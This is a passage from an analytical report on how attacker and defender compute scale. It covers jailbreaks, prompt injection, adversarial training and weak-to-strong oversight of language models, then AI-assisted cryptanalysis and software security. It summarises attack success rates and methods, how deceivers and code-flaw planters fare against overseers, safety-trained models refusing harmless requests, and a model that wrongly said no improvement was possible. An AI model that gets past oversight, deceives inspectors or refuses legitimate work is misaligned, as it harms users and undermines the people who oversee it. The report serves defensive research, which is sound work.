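In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the test on twelve openly available models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, forcing each to reason for between 100 and 16,000 tokens. As reasoning length increased, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%, and its success at keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. There was no clear gain on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them however long it reasoned.

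These figures can be compared with those for the game programs by counting each test as a game between model and attacker. Going from 35% to 75% is then worth about 300 Elo points. The model reasoned 160 times as long, or 7.3 doublings, so it gained about 41 points per doubling. KataGo gained the same amount per doubling of search against the adversary that built rings. At that rate, QwQ-32B would need another 15 doublings to ignore 99% of the planted instructions, which would bring its reasoning to around half a billion tokens per answer. The model gained only 23 points per doubling at keeping the password secret.

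The benefit of longer reasoning disappears if the attacker can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked whether the reasoning contained the material the attacker was after. For one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the share of cases in which the reasoning contained no planted instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000, since every extra token is another chance for such material to appear. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A password is lost as soon as it appears in the reasoning, whereas a planted instruction does no harm if the model considers it and then ignores it.

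McDonald and colleagues propose that results on images were weak because extra reasoning helps only when training has already prepared the model to make sense of the attacked input. A model with 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning on altered pictures. After they retrained its image-processing part to handle such alterations, the same increase in reasoning helped considerably more. Differences in model size did not explain their results. KataGo's search similarly depended on its network, and could correct a misjudged ring only slowly while the network kept rating the position as won.

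Results for newer models are just as uneven. *Safety Paradox* (2026) reports that one type of jailbreak succeeded against GPT-5 in 99.0% of attempts without extended reasoning and 33.7% at a low reasoning setting, which used about 600 tokens. Against GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open model, it never succeeded at the high setting. Against another model, it succeeded in 94% to 96% of attempts at every setting, but that model used only about 120 reasoning tokens each time. A higher setting therefore doesn't guarantee more reasoning, and this result is weak evidence of what more reasoning would have done. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) found that longer reasoning can even weaken the internal signal that accompanies refusals, in tests of Qwen3-14B with up to 47,000 tokens.

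### More attempts against more reasoning

Attackers also gain from more compute, and the simplest way to use it is to make more attempts. In the prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.5 reported by The Decoder, the attacker gained about 122 Elo points per doubling of attempts up to ten, and 63 per doubling from ten to a hundred. The first figure is close to the 120 points per doubling in the game of drawing random numbers.

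QwQ-32B gained 41 points per doubling of its reasoning. If both rates applied to the same contest, the defender would have to multiply its reasoning by about 1,000 to offset an attacker's increase from one attempt to ten, and by another 36 to offset an increase from ten to a hundred. These numbers are only a rough guide because the two sets of tests used different models and attacks. The defender is also at a disadvantage because it must do the extra reasoning on every request, including the vast majority that come from honest users.

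A developer can limit an attacker's attempts by blocking accounts that keep trying. This may protect the model more than much extra reasoning would, but it doesn't help when the attacker can practise on a private copy of the model.

### Model size and adversarial training

A developer can instead spend the compute before release. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using Pythia models (2023) with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models (2024) with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as telling spam from ordinary email. An attack succeeded if adding text to a message made the model change a correct answer. Howe and colleagues excluded messages that a model misclassified before the attack, so that lack of ability didn't count as lack of robustness.

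Without training against attacks, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. More recent chat models also tended to resist better when they were larger in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), but with only seven models the trend was not statistically significant. Jailbreaks succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 31% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion.

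Adversarial training worked much better. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added the attacked messages to its training data and trained it again. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each round used more.

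The attacker's success also rose smoothly with its compute. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship as

S / (1 − S) = c × K^a

where S is the attack's success rate, K is the compute spent on attacking one message, and c and a are constants that depend on the model and the task. Neumann and Gros's formula for board games has the same form, with the odds of winning growing as a power of compute.

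Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender trains longer. For every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its training compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before. If the attacker's requirement grew as the square root of the defender's compute, for example, a defender that used 100 times as much compute would make the attacker use only 10 times as much. These comparisons hold model size fixed, so they isolate the effect of compute.

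For a given amount of adversarial training, attackers needed more compute to attack larger models. If this trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility, and none of their models had reached that point.

The defender also spends compute only once to protect every message, while the attacker must spend it again for each message they attack. In one test, the defender spent 0.001% of the compute used for a Pythia model's original training. This reduced the success rate of an attack that used a tenth as much compute per message from 50% to below 10%. An attacker who needs only one success may still need little compute.

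The protection was also partly specific to the attack. Larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different part of the message, while smaller models kept less. No model reliably stayed robust when the text appeared in a very different part.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data to find how much adversarial training it takes to push the attack's success rate below 10%. The compute required grew as the model's size to the power 0.60 (uncertainty range 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much compute for its defence and ten times as much for its original training, so the defence became a smaller share of the total. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but it describes a fixed attack. The defence would need more compute if the attacker's compute grew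 along with the models.

### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied capability instead. They had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings, with 29 targets that included o3 and other leading models of early 2025. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts per method for each of 50 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the result of the best method. This limit was the same for every attacker, but compute was not quite fixed because larger attackers use more of it per attempt.

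They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the median fitted curve for the attack's success rate S is

ln(S / (1 − S)) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. The curve gives it the following chances.

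| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 85% | 5% |

Attackers lose most of their power once the target is clearly more capable than they are. A curve fitted only to the Qwen2.5 family also predicted the results for OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models fairly well. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy, which suggests that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge.

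Panfilov and colleagues used the curve to forecast how often human attackers will succeed. They assumed that a human attacker would score 89.8% on the test. Such an attacker would succeed 49% of the time against a target that scores 85%, and 11% of the time against one that scores 95%. The forecast also assumes that current attack methods stay typical and that a test of academic knowledge measures the abilities that matter in an attacker.

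Factors other than capability also protect a model. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their capability scores predicted, apparently because of heavy safety training, which also made some of them refuse harmless requests.

A low score is not a firm limit on an attacker either. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gave small models extra training as attackers and tested them against GPT-4.1. On a standard set of harmful requests, the training raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 37% to 84.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model from the same family reached 60% without the training. The training was worth about 390 Elo points to the smaller model and more than made up for the difference in size. Like the adversary that beat KataGo, this attacker became much more effective by practising one narrow skill.

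### Weaker overseers and stronger opponents

The target of a jailbreak has to protect only itself, whereas Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one. They rated language models separately as overseers and as opponents in four games, then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

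One game was Mafia, in which five villagers talk among themselves and try to vote out a hidden sixth player who is eliminating them. More capable models played both roles better, but capability helped the villagers, who had to detect deception, more than it helped the deceiver. In debates, a judge had to decide which of two models was defending the right answer. Greater capability helped judges but did not help debaters win. But when models hid flaws in computer code, capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked.

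Engels and colleagues then calculated what would happen if oversight proceeded in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the separate chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, all four would succeed 66% of the time. With the best number of steps, oversight across a gap of 400 general Elo points had a 13.5% chance of success in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. For comparison, a player 400 points behind in an ordinary Elo contest scores 9%.

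Engels and colleagues did not run a whole chain of overseers, so these percentages come from lines fitted to single games. Their debates were also simpler than the protocols for which proofs exist. The researchers also did not vary how much compute a given model used, so the results don't show whether a weaker judge could match a stronger one by reasoning for longer. A direct test would keep both debaters fixed and increase the judge's reasoning until it performed as well as a judge rated 400 points higher.

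### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Many tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks, but real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that rely on clearer instructions to the model, the success rate was as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks and above 95% with adapted ones. They also held a contest in which more than 500 participants broke every defence included.

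This is a reason to give less weight to some of the earlier results. Wu and colleagues took their planted instructions from a fixed collection, so their models might have gained less from longer reasoning against an attacker who adapted to it. The contest also suggests that human attackers are not yet as close to obsolete as the capability curve implies, although the defended models were not necessarily the most capable ones.

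Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's compute because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much compute it would take to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the way that good encryption is. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes also measuring the compute required, by reporting an attack's success as a function of the compute behind it. This measure would be roughly the equivalent for language models of training-compute robustness for Go programs. A fixed limit on the number of attempts can hide large differences in compute, since one attempt may take far more than another.

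*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest experiment so far, in which OpenAI trained a model to carry out prompt injections while a varied group of defending models trained to resist it. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. The finished attacker found successful attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. In scenarios from a 2025 contest, it succeeded in more cases than human attackers had, and it kept improving with more compute per attack.

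Wallace and colleagues also tested one attacking model, without training it further, under two conditions with the same number of attempts. The model succeeded more often when it could learn from its earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts. Calculations that treat attempts as independent may therefore understate a persistent attacker's chance of success.

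OpenAI used the trained attacker to strengthen GPT-5.6, which in July 2026 was its model most resistant to prompt injection, though Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved. OpenAI has an advantage that KataGo's developer lacked, because few outsiders could afford to train an attacker on that scale. But the Go programs that had learned to beat every known adversary still lost to new adversaries trained against the finished programs. The comparable test for GPT-5.6 would be to train a new attacker after the model's release and give it enough attempts to learn how the model fails.

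## Cryptography and software security

Cryptographers can calculate in advance how much work an attack will take, which nobody can do for jailbreaking a language model. They choose keys so that a defender with a phone can hold off an attacker with every computer on Earth, but this margin lasts only until someone finds a better attack.

### What an extra bit costs each side

A key is a secret number, and the most basic attack, brute force, is to try every possible key. There are 2^n keys of n bits, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A billion machines each testing a trillion keys a second would take 11 billion years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one.

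Longer keys require very little extra computation from the defender. AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data, scrambles its input in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes about 40% more computation to use, but it multiplies the work of a brute-force attack by 3.4 × 10^38.

An attacker guessing keys gains from extra compute at an ordinary rate. Trying twice as many keys doubles the chance of success, which is worth about 120 Elo points while the chance is small, as in the game of drawing random numbers. But an attacker who gets one guess at a 128-bit key starts about 15,400 points behind the defender.

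### The attack on HAWK

These figures assume that the attacker knows no faster method than brute force. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was designed to resist quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one researcher and its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs. The researcher did not specialize in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

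Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and a scheme has b bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^b operations. Halving the bits reduces the number of operations to its square root. For example, an attack that took 2^128 operations would take 2^64, or 18 billion billion times fewer.

A year earlier, van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that a shortcut of this kind would halve HAWK's security bits, but they had not found one that worked. The actual attack halves the size of the hardest problem the attacker has to solve, but it is estimated to reduce the number of security bits by only 28% to 41%. The table uses Anthropic's figures for the smallest version of HAWK and figures from Straznickas and Weis (2026), *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, for the other two.

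| Version | Operations before | Operations after | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 8 × 10^31 times |

Recovering a key for HAWK-256, a practice target never meant for real use, now takes about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). The same server would previously have needed about 28,000 years, if the estimates are right. HAWK-512 is still impractical to break, since a billion machines performing a trillion operations a second would need about 10,000 years.

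### When longer keys restore the margin

HAWK's designers could have restored the lost strength with longer keys. Even after the attack, HAWK-1024 has 182 bits of security, more than the 150 that HAWK-512 had before it. According to *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026), the public key is 1,024 bytes in HAWK-512 and 2,440 in HAWK-1024, and the signature is 555 bytes and 1,221 bytes respectively. Together, the key and signature take 2.3 times as much space in the larger version.

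That increase is tiny compared with those in this report's chess matches, but HAWK also had to compete with other signature schemes. The larger version takes up about as much space as the smallest version of ML-DSA, an existing standard whose mathematical basis has received more scrutiny. HAWK's team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, explaining that doubling its parameters would make it uncompetitive.

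Longer keys work against this attack because the computation it needs still grows exponentially with key size. They help much less when an attack's computation grows more slowly. In November 2026 the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed another Anthropic result, a quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind the new US standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest standard keys this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations on a large quantum computer, so the attack is no practical threat. But the number of operations grows roughly like n^(log n) as one size parameter, n, increases, which is much slower than 2^n.

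An example with invented constants shows the difference. Suppose one attack takes 2^(n/4) operations and another takes n^(log₂ n).

| n | Exponential attack | Slower-growing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^128 | 2^81 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^100 |

Doubling n squares the work of the first attack but adds only 17 to 19 bits to the work of the second. The current standards avoid this problem by keeping n fixed and adding more components. In the worst case, the attacker's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length, so longer keys are almost useless. This happened to SIKE, an earlier candidate that researchers broke in an hour on a laptop.

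### Using compute to look for a better attack

The HAWK attack cost $100,000, most of it for compute. Anthropic used that compute to look for a better method instead of trying keys. Against HAWK-512, the result helped as much as doubling the attacker's compute 42 times, which is more brute force than any budget could buy.

The same approach gained far less against AES. For about another $100,000, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version, which has 7 of the 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. That is equivalent to 8 to 10 doublings of compute. The attack remains impractical, and full AES is unaffected. Claude at first responded that no improvement was possible and needed several prompts to keep looking. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against three other algorithms.

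A successful search can therefore be worth far more than its compute, but these cases don't show the typical return. Anthropic chose to publish its strongest attacks, so failed searches are mostly missing from the record. CIRG has asked AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. *CryptanalysisBench* covers a broader set of 191 tasks. The Hacker News reports that five models broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier, but only 6 to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one.

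Checking a new idea can also take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview found the AES improvement in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether the recovered key worked.

### The RSA records of 2026

RSA, an older system that protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of finding two secret primes from their product. Factoring that product is far faster than trying every key, so RSA keys must be longer than keys for a cipher like AES to be as strong. An 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit key for such a cipher, according to *New RSA number factored*.

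Researchers track progress in factoring with a published list of challenge numbers. The 829-bit RSA-250, factored in February 2020, held the record until Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, one of the researchers behind the HAWK attack, factored an 896-bit number with Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two primes.

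New mathematics played little part. *Is RSA broken?*, a site that monitors such records, attributes them to faster engineering, namely running the established factoring method on graphics processors. Claude helped Weis adapt existing software to these chips, and the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*

The usual formula for how the work of this method grows with the number N is

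work ∝ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

RSA-896 should be about 7 times as hard to factor as RSA-250, which took about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors. The same processors would have needed around 18,000 core-years for RSA-896. It was factored on GPUs instead, and each GPU-year replaced about 600 core-years, or about nine doublings. This gain comes from both faster hardware and software rewritten to use it, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

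Nine doublings are far too few to break the 2,048-bit keys in common use. The formula implies that these keys are 35 billion times as hard to break as RSA-896, so breaking one would take 35 doublings, or about a trillion GPU-years. The defender needs roughly 12 times as much computation to sign a message with a 2,048-bit key as with an 896-bit key, which is 2.3 times shorter.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents working with cryptographers also found methods that reduce the compute needed to factor these older RSA keys and to forge signatures. By the formula above, factoring a 1,024-bit key without the new methods would take only about 900 GPU-years.

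The estimate of a trillion GPU-years for 2,048-bit keys assumes that attackers have only published methods. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the details but said that the new quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

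Three US government bodies, ONCD, NSA, and CISA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two companies still moved up the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. Replacement can't protect messages an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can keep them until a better method or more compute is available, whereas a chess player has to move before time runs out.

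### How far attacking agents get with more compute

Software security has no counterpart to key length. Attackers look for mistakes in programs and networks, and defenders try to find and fix them first. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much extra compute helps an attacker. It had language models attack a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

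The number of steps completed rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million increased it by up to 59%. Better models made a much larger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. If GPT-4o had gained one step (59% of its score) from every tenfold increase in tokens, it would have needed about 100 million times as many tokens to match Claude Opus 4.6.

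The ratio is far smaller for models closer in ability. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 in the institute's later evaluation. Opus 4.6 had gained about 6 steps from the previous tenfold increase in tokens, so another tenfold increase might have been enough to match Mythos Preview. This estimate is extrapolated from a single network with no defenders responding to the attack. A real defender could block an intruder partway through, and more compute might then help the attacker less.

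### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers do. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, seven teams' automated systems searched open-source software into which the organisers had inserted flaws. They found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not inserted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average task cost about $152.

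Outside the contest, repairs lag much further behind. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so if that share holds, the number they exploit has also doubled, to around 1,400.

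VulnCheck also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% had a fix. Some of the reports were probably too recent to have been dealt with, but the contrast with the DARPA contest suggests that writing a repair is not the main obstacle. Maintainers have to confirm that each flaw is real and that the repair breaks nothing else, and users then have to install it. Unless these steps speed up, spending extra compute on finding flaws only adds to the backlog.

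Organisations with enough staff can fix flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

Fixing most of a program's flaws may not be enough to protect it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender fixes 90 of them, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each of the other ten. The attacker then has a 65% chance of finding at least one. If the defender fixes 99, that chance drops to 10%.

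The attacker's chance also depends on how similar the two sides' methods are. If both use the same model and the defender searches first with more compute, the remaining flaws are mostly ones the model has trouble finding. An attacker with a better method may find those flaws, however much compute the defender has used.

The 2026 figures can't show how much extra compute would make up for a weaker method, because nobody knows how much compute attackers used or which models they had, and both sides' tools improved during the year. Exploitation may also have been low because attackers had little interest in most of the flaws. In a controlled test, an attacking and a defending agent would get the same software, and the defender would have the first chance to find and fix flaws. Researchers would increase the defender's compute until the attacker stopped succeeding, then repeat the test with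 a stronger attacker.

### Proofs about software

A defender can prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, which removes the need to find them one by one before an attacker does. In formal verification, someone states a property of the program as a mathematical claim and writes a proof that a computer can check step by step. Testing can't give the same assurance, because even a 100-byte input has about 10^241 possible values. If the proof covers them all, an attacker can't find an input that violates the property, even with more compute or a better search.

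Such proofs used to take too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to repair flaws it had found in the code.

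Each guarantee covers only the property that was proved. For one library, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or errors that don't involve memory. Proofs about code also don't rule out hardware faults or mistakes in the specification.

In cryptographic software, the choice of which property to prove matters. Proofs can rule out programming errors like those Mythos Preview had earlier found in several cryptographic libraries. But HAWK's weakness was in the algorithm itself, so a proof that a program implemented HAWK correctly would not have prevented the attack.

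Developers also have to update a proof when they change the code it covers. If AI can do this routinely, the defender's workload will depend mainly on how much code there is and how often it changes, no longer on how much compute attackers use to look for the flaws that the proof rules out.
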